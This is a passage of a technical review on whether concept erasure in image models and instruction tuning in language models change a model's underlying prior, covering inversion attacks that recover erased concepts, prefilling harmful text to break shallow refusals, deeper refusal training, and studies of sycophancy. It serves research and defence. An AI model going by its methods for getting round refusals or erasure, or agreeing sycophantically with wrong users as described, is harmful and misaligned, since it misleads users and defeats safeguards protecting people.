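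The classifier has learned from pictures of the concept, so with strong guidance its gradient, rather than the model, could produce some of the concept's features. Ho and Salimans' worry that guided images may merely fool the classifier also applies here, though judging the results with a different classifier would help. A researcher could measure how much the gradient can produce by steering a model towards something absent from its training data. The probe also tests the prior only if the model's own prediction comes from the null prompt, because when the prompt names the concept, the gradient has to counteract the edit.

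Lu and colleagues conclude from all their probes that most existing methods rely on guidance-based avoidance. The evidence is good for UCE and ESD, where several probes with different weaknesses give consistent results. Lu and colleagues also gradually increased the strength of each edit and tracked how the outputs changed. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily further from the original concept, while with ESD they became something like unprompted output and then changed little. This fits their two categories, although all the images came from prompts naming the concept.

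### The cost to unrelated concepts

The three methods that resisted completion also did the most damage to other concepts. Lu and colleagues had each model, with one concept erased, draw the other twelve. Accuracy was 75.0% after UCE but 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO. When these last two methods erased Van Gogh's style, pictures of churches and pictures in Picasso's style were also visibly worse.

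Lu and colleagues suggest that making one kind of image less likely distorts the likelihood of similar images. This is plausible for a network whose weights serve many concepts at once, but the table shows no fixed ratio between lost accuracy on unrelated concepts and reduced completion. Task vectors score 14.6 points lower than UCE on unrelated concepts and reduce completion from 42.7% to 2.4%. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy by another 8.2 points but completion by only 1.3 more. STEREO reduced accuracy as much as gradient ascent did and resisted late completion much less well.

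Gradient ascent is also a crude way to change a prior. It has no natural stopping point, and Lu and colleagues used very little training so that the model would stay usable. A method that specified what should happen to every other image might do less damage. The figures therefore reflect the damage from these particular methods, which is probably more than a prior edit has to cause. They also miss some damage, because twelve other objects and styles are a small sample of what people ask an image model to draw.

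### Working backwards from a finished picture

Inversion finds the starting noise from which a model would regenerate a given image. It relies on deterministic samplers such as DDIM, whose steps follow a formula and can therefore be run in reverse, from image to noise. The reversal is approximate because each backward step requires the network's prediction for an image that has not been computed yet. The basic method uses the prediction from the neighbouring step instead, and better methods repeat the calculation until the prediction and the image agree.

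Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, used inversion to test nine erasure methods and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). They took pictures of each concept, used the edited model to find the starting noise for each one, and ran the model forwards from that noise. With all nine methods, the edited model closely reproduced the pictures. The inversion used the pictures' captions, so it worked even when the text described the content.

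Their argument is that an edited model has not forgotten a concept if ordinary-looking noise produces good pictures of it. To test whether the noise is ordinary, they calculate its likelihood under the bell curve from which the sampler normally draws. For a noise vector z with k entries, the negative log-likelihood is

½ k log 2π + ½ ‖z‖²

They do this for noise recovered from pictures of the concept (the set E), for noise recovered from everyday photographs (R), and for true random noise (N). Their relative distance is

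d = EMD(E, N) / EMD(R, N)

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far one set of values has to shift to match another. A value near 1 means that pictures of the concept need noise no stranger than everyday photographs do. A thorough erasure should give a high value, and the paper illustrates one with a value of 43. The highest that any method reached was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes.

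The unedited model's score for parachutes was already a little above 2, so ESD hardly changed it. Its score for tench was below 1. Many of the edited models scored about the same as the unedited one, so these edits did little to make the recovered noise less likely.

It is less clear that the recovered noise is likely in absolute terms. The formula depends only on the length of z, not on the pattern of the noise. After a method called EraseDiff had removed nudity from a model, for example, the negative log-likelihood averaged about 24,400 for noise recovered from nude pictures and 24,900 for noise recovered from everyday photographs. Random noise averages 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91, so the noise for the erased concept is about 12 standard deviations above average, and the noise for everyday photographs is even further away. The vectors for the erased concept are only about 6%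 or 7% longer than normal, but with 16,384 entries a random draw would essentially never be that long. Slightly shorter vectors nearby might give almost the same picture, so the content may still be reachable, but the measure doesn't show how often it would appear.

### Why a starting noise is not enough

Inferring memory from inversion has a more basic problem. With very small steps and smooth predictions, a deterministic sampler pairs each noise vector with exactly one image, and vice versa. Every picture therefore has a starting noise, even a picture of something absent from the training data, so finding that noise shows only that the inversion worked.

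How likely the model is to draw a dog depends on the share of starting noises that lead to dogs. Suppose the noise is a single number from a bell curve centred on zero, and an edited model draws a dog only when that number falls between 0 and 0.0001. Inverting a picture of a dog gives a value close to zero, where the bell curve is highest, so the noise scores very well on likelihood. Yet a random draw falls in that range only about once in 25,000 tries. An edit could make dogs thousands of times rarer by shrinking the range without making the noise inside it look unusual.

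For each of five pictures per concept, Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten starting noise vectors, far apart from one another, that regenerated nearly the same picture. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable if so many different noises lead to it. But finding ten distant vectors doesn't establish how much of the noise space leads to the concept. The edited and unedited models could do equally well on this test for dogs even if they generated dogs at very different rates.

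To check whether inversion is so powerful that it can reproduce any image equally well, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, inverted the result on a model with churches erased, and regenerated it. It can't. The copy was poor, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better) of 15 decibels, compared with 25 or more for normal pictures, and the shuffled picture's starting noise was less likely than the intact church's. However, when they put the copy's patches back in order, CLIP's similarity to the word "church" was only about 10% lower than for the original photograph, so the process had preserved much of the church even though the shuffled picture no longer looked like one.

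### Inversion with an empty prompt

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared inversion with prompts on ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts. They erased ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and used an object detector to count how often each one reappeared. In some runs, they found the starting noise with the edited model. In others, they used the original model, as an outsider without access to the edited weights might. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the erased object.

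| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object, random noise | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Empty prompt, noise from the edited model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Empty prompt, noise from the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Empty prompt, noise from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.9 | 78.1 | 90.5 |

When the edited model supplied the noise, all three methods scored close to the 96.1% that the unedited model reached with ordinary prompts. Weng and colleagues do not report inversion on an unedited model, but it could not have scored much higher. Inversion is also a flawed test of whether the concept remains in the model because, as Weng and colleagues say, the recovered noise inherently preserves information about the concept.

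The row with noise from the original model is more revealing because it tests whether the edit changed the unprompted predictions. If the edit didn't change them, noise that produces a cat in the original model will produce the same cat in the edited model. This happened with UCE, which scored 95.2%. UCE can accidentally shift the null prompt's output, but the shift here was evidently very small. This is close to direct evidence that UCE is a conditioning edit.

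With ESD the figure fell to 57.3%, and to 34% for deer and 30% for trucks. ESD must have changed the unprompted predictions substantially, at least on the paths that lead to these objects. This test is much more sensitive than Bui and colleagues' CLIP scores for the empty prompt, which had suggested that erasure has little effect on unprompted output.

A change in the unprompted predictions could still be general drift and not a drop in the concept's likelihood. Inverting pictures of other things would distinguish the two: if noise for a bicycle also stopped producing a bicycle, the edit had merely disturbed the null branch. Noise from Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes the picture more complicated. It comes from a different model from the one that ESD edited, version 1.4, yet it brought the object back in 89.9% of cases. Weng and colleagues suggest that noise from another model falls outside the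 region where ESD learned to suppress the concept. If so, ESD lowers the concept's likelihood along the routes that its base model normally takes and leaves other routes open. (UCE went the other way, from 95.2% to 78.1%, so mismatched noise does not always help.)

The prompt still mattered after inversion. When the prompt named the erased object and the noise came from the original model, the rates fell to 39.5% for ESD, 34.7% for UCE and 28.0% for Receler. For UCE, adding the object's name to the prompt made the object appear about a third as often, which illustrates avoidance.

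Weng and colleagues also built a defence that indirectly tests where the information comes from. At one point during sampling, it replaces the region of the picture linked to the concept with fresh noise, so the edited model has to fill that region from the surrounding picture and its own prior. With an empty prompt and noise from the edited model, the rate fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Much of what came back under plain inversion therefore depended on the recovered noise. The remaining 35% to 54% is hard to judge without the unedited model's figure, because even a model with the concept fully intact might often fill the region with something else.

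### What an untrained network can reproduce

*TINA* (2026) introduced a more accurate form of inversion that uses only the empty prompt. It reported that this consistently restored erased concepts, and concluded that cutting the link between text and image offers false security. The same group then ran the most important control for inversion. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to a denoising network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so cannot contain any trace of Van Gogh or Taylor Swift.

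In a random network, automatic classifiers still detected Van Gogh's style in 48% of basic inversion attempts and Taylor Swift in 86%. With TINA, the rates were 60% and 88%. Neither method can therefore establish that an edited model has retained Taylor Swift's likeness.

The sampling formulas suggest how this happens. If a network's predictions are close to zero, each backward step only makes the picture slightly fainter. The final "noise" is then a faint copy of the picture, and running the steps forwards brightens it again. Xiang and colleagues did find that the recovered vectors were much too small. They measure this with the squared length of the image vector, which they call its energy. If x₀ is the clean image, aₜ and σₜ are the weights of image and noise at step t, and D is the number of entries, the expected energy is

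aₜ² ‖x₀‖² + σₜ² D

As noise replaces the image, this quantity should move from the energy of a picture towards D, but on the random network it moved in the opposite direction.

TINA+ penalises any path whose energy falls far below the expected value. It also starts from a slightly noised copy of the picture, because the first backward steps are unreliable. This starting point alone reduced false recoveries to 28% and 60%. Adding the energy penalty reduced both rates to zero.

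Xiang and colleagues used this safeguard when testing twelve erasure methods. The table compares TINA+ with the strongest of five prompt-based attacks, averaged over the eight methods tested on each concept.

| Erased concept | Strongest prompt attack | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5% | 91.7% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| Church | 49.8% | 89.5% |
| Garbage truck | 39.3% | 79.3% |
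| Parachute | 56.8% | 88.5% |
| Tench | 32.3% | 75.0% |

The gap between prompt attacks and inversion is widest for methods that train against adversarial prompts. After STEREO erased three celebrities, no prompt attack recovered any of them, but TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of attempts, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. The results also extend to PixArt, which uses a newer architecture, the diffusion transformer. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, prompts produced none, but inversion produced a parachute from 42 of 50 pictures.

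These results are much better evidence than the earlier ones because they rule out the crudest way of copying the input. They show that the edited models still denoise these pictures in a way that a random network does not, and that a model's resistance to prompts does little to predict what it will do with other inputs.

These results do not quite show that the concept remains. The energy rule checks only the size of the vectors, as Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood measure does, and Xiang and colleagues designed the rule around a failure they had seen on a random network. That network scores zero under the rule, which confirms that the rule fixes that failure. A model trained without any images of parachutes is a much harder case. It could generate cloth, sky, ropes and people, and might use these to regenerate a particular parachute well enough for a classifier to recognize it.

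The scores do not rule out this possibility. For churches, seven of the eight methods scored between 90% and 94%, although they edit the model in very different ways. Either all seven left churches equally intact, or the score depends more on the input picture than on the model. STEREO's lower score of 78% could reflect real removal or the general damage that Lu and colleagues found.

Xiang and colleagues also found that the recovered noise for four kinds of object did not group by object, but the models' internal activity formed four clear clusters. They interpret this as a sign that the noise reactivates representations of the concepts. However, each object had its own edited model, so the clusters could instead reflect the four different sets of weights. Running all the noise through one network would distinguish between these explanations.

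The empty-prompt results indicate fairly clearly that UCE did not remove the erased concept from the prior, because noise from the original model still produces the concept. None of the inversion studies tests gradient ascent or task vectors, two of the methods that best resisted completion and seem most likely to have changed the prior. The studies also lack a comparison model trained without the concept.

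## What instruction tuning changes in a base language model

Many researchers think that instruction tuning adds little to what a base model can do. In their view, the base model can already write like a patient assistant, a careless one or an angry forum user, and tuning makes it write like the patient assistant almost every time. If a model learned to refuse harmful requests this way, it could still write the harmful answers, and the tuning would have edited its conditioning rather than its underlying generative prior.

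### Selecting a format or a character

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples could produce a good assistant, and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues summarise it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) as the idea that tuning might only teach a base model to "select a subdistribution of data formats for interacting with users". A thousand examples can't teach a model much chemistry or history, so most of the knowledge in its answers must come from pretraining. The result is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a few examples could still change how a model responds in many situations.

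According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic writes in its announcement of the persona selection model that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

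A character has habits and judgements as well as a format, so selecting a different character could change a model's answers on subjects the tuning data never mentioned. The word "refines" also allows for tuning to alter the character. Marks and colleagues leave open how completely *the persona selection model* describes an assistant, including whether there are sources of agency outside the character.

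### Reward training as a reweighting

For reinforcement learning, the idea of selection has an exact form. Let p₀(y | x) be the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that response. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x))

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

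p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p₁)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is at its largest, zero, when p equals p₁.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution whether the reward is based on human preferences or on automatic checks of correctness. TILDE's target for image models also has this form, with an energy in place of the reward.

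Suppose the reward for a harmful answer is 1 lower than for a refusal, and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1. Training then divides the odds of the harmful answer by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. If the starting model gave the harmful answer 90% of the time, its odds fall from 9 to about 0.0004, and the tuned model gives it about once in 2,450 requests. A larger β preserves much more of the original behaviour. At β = 0.5, the odds are divided by only 7.4, and the model still gives the harmful answer 55% of the time. No finite reward difference brings the probability to zero, because it only divides the odds by a finite number.

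If all harmful answers to a request earn the same reward, the formula reduces their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. On the rare occasions when the ideal tuned model gives a harmful answer, it draws that answer from the starting model's distribution over harmful answers to that request.

The formula also applies to each prompt separately. It sets no target for prompts outside the training, such as text without the chat template, so the objective describes an edit to prompt conditioning, although in practice training may also change the model's outputs on those prompts. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, so p₀ isn't quite the base model's distribution.

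### How alike base and tuned models are

To test the superficial alignment hypothesis, Lin and colleagues gave 1,000 instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model, and recorded its most probable token at each step of its reply. They then gave the same instruction and partial reply to the base model, Llama-2-7B, and checked where that token ranked. It was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

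Instruction tuning most affected words that convey style or caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and rarely affected words that convey facts. The tuned and base models also differed less as the reply went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token ranked, on average, within the base model's top five.

These percentages probably make the models look more alike than they are. Much of any text is easy to predict, so even two unrelated models would agree on a large share of it. The base model also had the tuned model's earlier words as context at every step. A single "cannot" in place of "can" could give two replies opposite meanings while barely lowering the agreement. Even at 92.2%, a 200-token reply contains about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three.

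Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because the base models wrote whole replies themselves. Each received a fixed prompt with general instructions and as few as three example answers in an assistant's style. The base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, both from 2023, then matched or surpassed their tuned versions on a set of 1,000 instructions. Since the weights had not changed, the base models must already have had the abilities this test measures.

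In later work, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much tuning narrows a model's output. Their measure, the branching factor, is

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy (the average of −log p) of a reply of N tokens. A branching factor of 6 means that the model's next token is on average as uncertain as the roll of a fair die. Tuning typically divided the branching factor by between 2 and 5. At the start of a reply the reduction could be tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion plausible openings and the tuned model about six.

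Yang and colleagues tested whether the narrow paths already existed in the base model. They had the base model, Llama-3-70B, write the replies, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor then fell towards that of a tuned model. They conclude that tuning steers the model onto predictable paths that pretraining had already created. Part of the fall may come from the design, because the small model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain. The small model also had the question as input, so its words could carry some information about the answer as well as a style.

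Their test scores support the same conclusion, at least for the larger model. Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% on science and mathematics questions and its tuned version scored 78.5%, with five worked examples in the prompt and moderate randomness in sampling. With more randomness, the base model fell to 63.5% and the tuned one only to 75.9%. Tuning seems to have made this model's answers more dependable without adding much knowledge. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained more, from 54.0% to 63.0% at the moderate setting, so selection may not explain all of tuning's effect on that model.

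The tuning stage that narrows the output most varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and direct preference optimisation (DPO) by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. Yang and colleagues also tested reasoning models that DeepSeek released in 2025 and found even lower branching factors than in ordinary tuned Llama models. The difference remained when they compared replies cut to the same length.

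### Refusals in the first few tokens

Refusals test the selection view more directly, because the first few words of a reply largely determine the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then started the base models' replies with similar refusal phrases and let the models finish. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful, with a range where the result varied by phrase.

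| Model | Base, no opening supplied | Base, refusal opening supplied | Tuned, no opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 2.1 to 16.4 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 1.0 to 14.1 | 2.1 |

When responses began with the most effective refusal phrase, the base models were about as safe as the tuned ones. People who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Tuning could therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal.

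Qi and colleagues checked whether tuning had done this by comparing the base and tuned models' predictions at each token of harmful answers to the same 330 instructions. The KL divergence between the two was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They also gave the tuned model the beginning of a harmful answer. As they made this beginning longer, the model's rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. Tuning had greatly reduced the chance that the model starts a harmful answer but had much less effect on the chance that it continues one.

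A model that followed the reweighting formula exactly would not have this gap. Suppose a reply has begun harmfully, and the starting model would stop and refuse only once in 1,000 times. If refusing earns 1 more in reward than continuing, the factor of 22,000 also multiplies the odds of refusing from that point, and the ideal tuned model would refuse about 96% of the time.

Real training falls short because it almost never includes replies that start to help with something harmful and then refuse. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write example answers this way. Reinforcement learning rewards replies that the model itself generates. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful openings, so training has almost no chance to correct what follows them.

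Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation that also covers the tokens included in training. They assume that, after a certain number of tokens of a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. Supervised training minimises −log p for each token of the example, so its push on the correct token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − p. For the first word of a refusal, which might have a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. For a later word that the base model already predicts with probability 0.99, it is 0.01. Training on a complete refusal therefore mostly changes how the reply begins.

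More generally, Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of a late prediction with respect to the weights is smaller than

C √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. Their theorem extends this to K steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If the gradients and second derivatives also stay within fixed limits, and the step size is small enough, the late predictions stay close to those of the base model throughout training.

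The largest step size the theorem allows is proportional to 1/K, which limits the total distance the weights can move, so part of the guarantee comes from assuming that training changes the model only a little. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning with a reward model.

The argument's main assumption holds only loosely in practice. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to roughly 0.5, not nearly 1. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals C, so it no longer gives late tokens a smaller limit. Lyu and colleagues describe the measurements as support for a "soft" version of the assumption, since the same continuation can usually be worded in several ways.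 The argument explains well why training tends to be shallow, but it does not prove that any real model's training must be.

Models from 2025 show the same weakness in behaviour. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how often models return to refusing after a harmful reply has begun. After 25 tokens of harmful text, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. Unlike Qi and colleagues' tests, these don't compare the models with their base versions, so they show that the refusals are shallow but not which predictions tuning changed.

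### Training refusals to hold later in a reply

Qi and colleagues add examples missing from the tuning data, in which the reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. These teach the model to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. They found that training on these examples increased the difference between base and tuned predictions further into a harmful answer, and often made the model more robust.

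Lyu and colleagues extend the idea to harmful text that appears at any point in a reply, including after a refusal has begun. For each training example, they try several positions and choose the one where the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text. They then train the model to return to its refusal from that position.

The table compares three kinds of further training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each mixed with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. It gives the percentage of replies that were harmful when the reply already contained 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text, either at its start or partway through a refusal.

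| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Within a refusal, 25 | Within a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after harmful text at any point | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, as the shallow-training explanation would predict. Both kinds of deeper training helped a great deal, but they worked best in situations like their training examples, which contained 50 tokens of harmful text. When harmful text was placed at the start of a reply, both methods did worse with 100 tokens of it than with 25. Qi and colleagues' method was also only partly effective against harmful text within a refusal.

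Zhang and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' training at much greater lengths. With 500 tokens of harmful text already in the reply, Gemma-2-9B with the deeper training refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of instructions, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the ordinary tuned model. The deeper training did not increase refusals on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the rate was 12.8%, compared with 14.0% before. The scoring checked only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so it would miss a model that changed the subject or refused later.

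Their own remedy needs no further training. At intervals during a reply, the software inserts the chat-template marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and lets the model write a few more tokens. Models that had been continuing a harmful answer often refused at that point. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of harmful text. In a second version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity at the inserted marker and stops the reply if it detects harm. With this version, refusal rates were nearly 100% across the open models, with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text.

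The marker's success suggests that tuning ties refusal closely to the tokens that open an assistant's turn. The model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless replies even when it keeps writing the harmful text, so detecting harm and stopping are partly separate. But the check runs outside the model, and anyone with the weights can leave it out.

Deeper training is harder to remove because it changes the weights. It covers more of the inputs that could lead to a harmful answer, but it still trains the model only on replies to harmful requests, so it does not necessarily change the underlying generative prior.

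### Changes beyond selection

Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, show that tuning changes more than a model's style. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested base and tuned models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They added one of seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact or wrongly solved examples, and counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer with it.

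Llama-3.1-8B switched away from a correct answer 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after it. OLMo-2, which had the highest relative count among four of the five base models, switched 280 times before tuning and about 7,150 times after. A base model that gets fewer answers right has fewer to abandon, but that could hardly explain Llama's 500-fold difference. The fifth family, Qwen2.5, switched less after tuning, falling from 5,580 times to about 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may have given the base model some of a tuned model's behavior, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

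For each cue, they also computed a direction in the model's internal activity by taking the difference between the average activity when the cue switched the answer and when it did not. In the tuned models, this direction predicted which answers would switch on new sets of questions, with average scores of 0.69 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting it from the model's activity corrected 7% to 20% of the errors, compared with less than 5% for a random direction, so it had some causal effect on the answers.

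In the four base models that rarely switched, the corresponding signal was only 0.01 to 0.09 above a control without the cue, and its direction had little in common with the tuned model's (cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning makes the signal three to five times as strong and changes its direction. The ratio is rough because they measured the base models' signal against the same questions without the cue, a stricter test than the random directions they used for the tuned models.

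Of the cues they compared in this way, a user's suggestion had by far the clearest trace in the base models. This fits the findings in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, where Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved. Heads are the parallel units in an attention layer that move information between tokens. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one group of heads in the earlier layers carries the user's stated opinion, and another in the later layers retrieves the answer.

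To compare this with the base model, Chen and colleagues presented the wrong answer as a plain statement, because a base model does not consistently treat one speaker as the user. The two models shared seven of their ten most influential early heads and nine of their ten most influential late heads. The average effect of the late heads barely changed with tuning, from 0.117 to 0.118. The early heads with the largest effects in the tuned model averaged 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing heads by their strength after tuning exaggerates the growth somewhat, and the effects across all early heads grew by about a third. But the late heads were chosen in the same way and showed almost no growth, so the difference between the two groups is probably real.

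Tuning therefore strengthened a response that the base model already had in a weaker form, which is more than choosing among fully formed behaviours. The part it strengthened processes the prompt's content, while the part that retrieves facts stayed the same, so in this one case the internal change resembles an edit to prompt conditioning. Both studies used models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues compared the tuned model with its base model only for Llama.

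In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model gave to what the participants did. Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, tuned models almost always predicted people less well than their base models did. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. These effects are small, but they appeared in every area of psychology examined and across prompt formats, and were largest for language and reasoning tasks.

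This is also one of the few findings with a direct comparison of base and tuned models from 2025 and 2026. The gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

Tuned models give less varied answers, which could make them worse at predicting varied people. Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models' most likely answer also matched people's choices less often than the base models' did. Tuning must have changed which answer came first, because only making the base model's top answer more likely would have left the match rate unchanged. Reweighting the base model's answers can change their order when the reward favours an answer that was previously second. The result therefore counts against the idea that tuning merely sharpens the base model's preferences, but not against selection in general.

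It also fits the idea of choosing a character, since a careful assistant would not make the same mistakes as a typical participant. Anthropic's point about human-like behaviour concerns how an assistant comes across, and an assistant can seem human in conversation and still predict poorly how people in general behave. Adding details such as the participant's age and education to the prompt changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, so prompting for a different character did not undo the effect of tuning.

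Further training does not always cause this loss. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments. It predicted people's behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model, even on tasks that were not in its training data.

Transcripts of experiments don't look much like requests to an assistant, so tuning evidently changed predictions well beyond the prompts for which the reward formula sets a target. But a model can get worse at predicting people in experiments without becoming less able to write harmful text.

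## Sampling a tuned language model without its chat format

Language models rarely have a trained equivalent of an image model's null prompt. There are at least three ways to see what a tuned model produces without a request, and each samples from a different distribution.

### Three substitutes for an empty prompt

The most literal option is to supply only the start token, a marker that many developers place before every training document. A base model has learned which words tend to follow that token across its training set, so sampling from it this way comes close to sampling p(x).

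A researcher can also write the first lines of an ordinary document, such as a news report, and have the model continue it without chat markers. The continuation depends on the opening, so it isn't an unconditional sample, but the opening can introduce subjects that would almost never come up by chance. If the tuned model produces some kind of content less often than its base model across many such openings, tuning has changed more than the model's behavior in the chat format.

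The remaining option is to prompt the model with only the tokens that open a user's turn in the chat template. The model then writes the user's message itself and usually goes on to answer it. Developers typically introduce these tokens only after pretraining, so the base model has no learned response to them. The tuned model's output therefore mainly reflects what it learned from its tuning data.

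### What the start token brings out

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) found that each family of language models had strong preferences when given minimal inputs that suggested no topic. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models often wrote religious text, and Qwen's often wrote multiple-choice questions. The output also often broke down into repeated phrases.

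Those shares would be surprising in a sample of the open web, but tuning may not be the cause. A developer can choose pretraining data rich in code, and OpenAI has not released a base version of gpt-oss for comparison. Even an untuned model can produce lopsided samples when given only its start token. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B, given only its start token, tends to write about coding or to begin with a question.

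Tuning adds another complication. Suppose that, from the start token alone, a tuned model writes a conversation with probability q and an ordinary document otherwise. Its distribution is then

p₁(x) = q · p₁(x | conversation) + (1 − q) · p₁(x | document)

Tuning can change q (the probability that a sample from the start token is a conversation), the content of conversations, or the content of ordinary documents. Suppose a base model almost never writes a conversation, and one in 10,000 of its documents contains a certain kind of harmful passage. Tuning raises q to 0.95, keeps the passage out of conversations and leaves ordinary documents unchanged. The passage now appears in one in 200,000 samples from the start token. Anyone who begins an ordinary document still gets it exactly as often as before, even though the drop looks like an edit to the prior.

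A developer might not notice if tuning distorted a language model's response to a bare start token, because in normal chat more text always follows that token before the model replies. Similar damage to an image model's null prediction would be visible in images generated with guidance.

### Recovering the tuning data from a chat marker

Sampling from an opening chat marker began as a way to make training data. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave the tuned Llama-3 models only the start of a user's turn, and the models wrote realistic requests. The researchers collected 4 million of these requests and the models' answers. In the set from the larger model, more than half of the requests were for information, and others were for creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics. Base Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on this kind of data, performed about as well on some tests as Meta's tuned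 version, which was trained on more than 10 million examples.

Supervised fine-tuning often scores the model only on its predictions for the assistant's answer, not for the user's message. Xu and colleagues noticed that models trained this way could, surprisingly, still write good requests, and guessed that the models had implicitly memorised the distribution of instructions.

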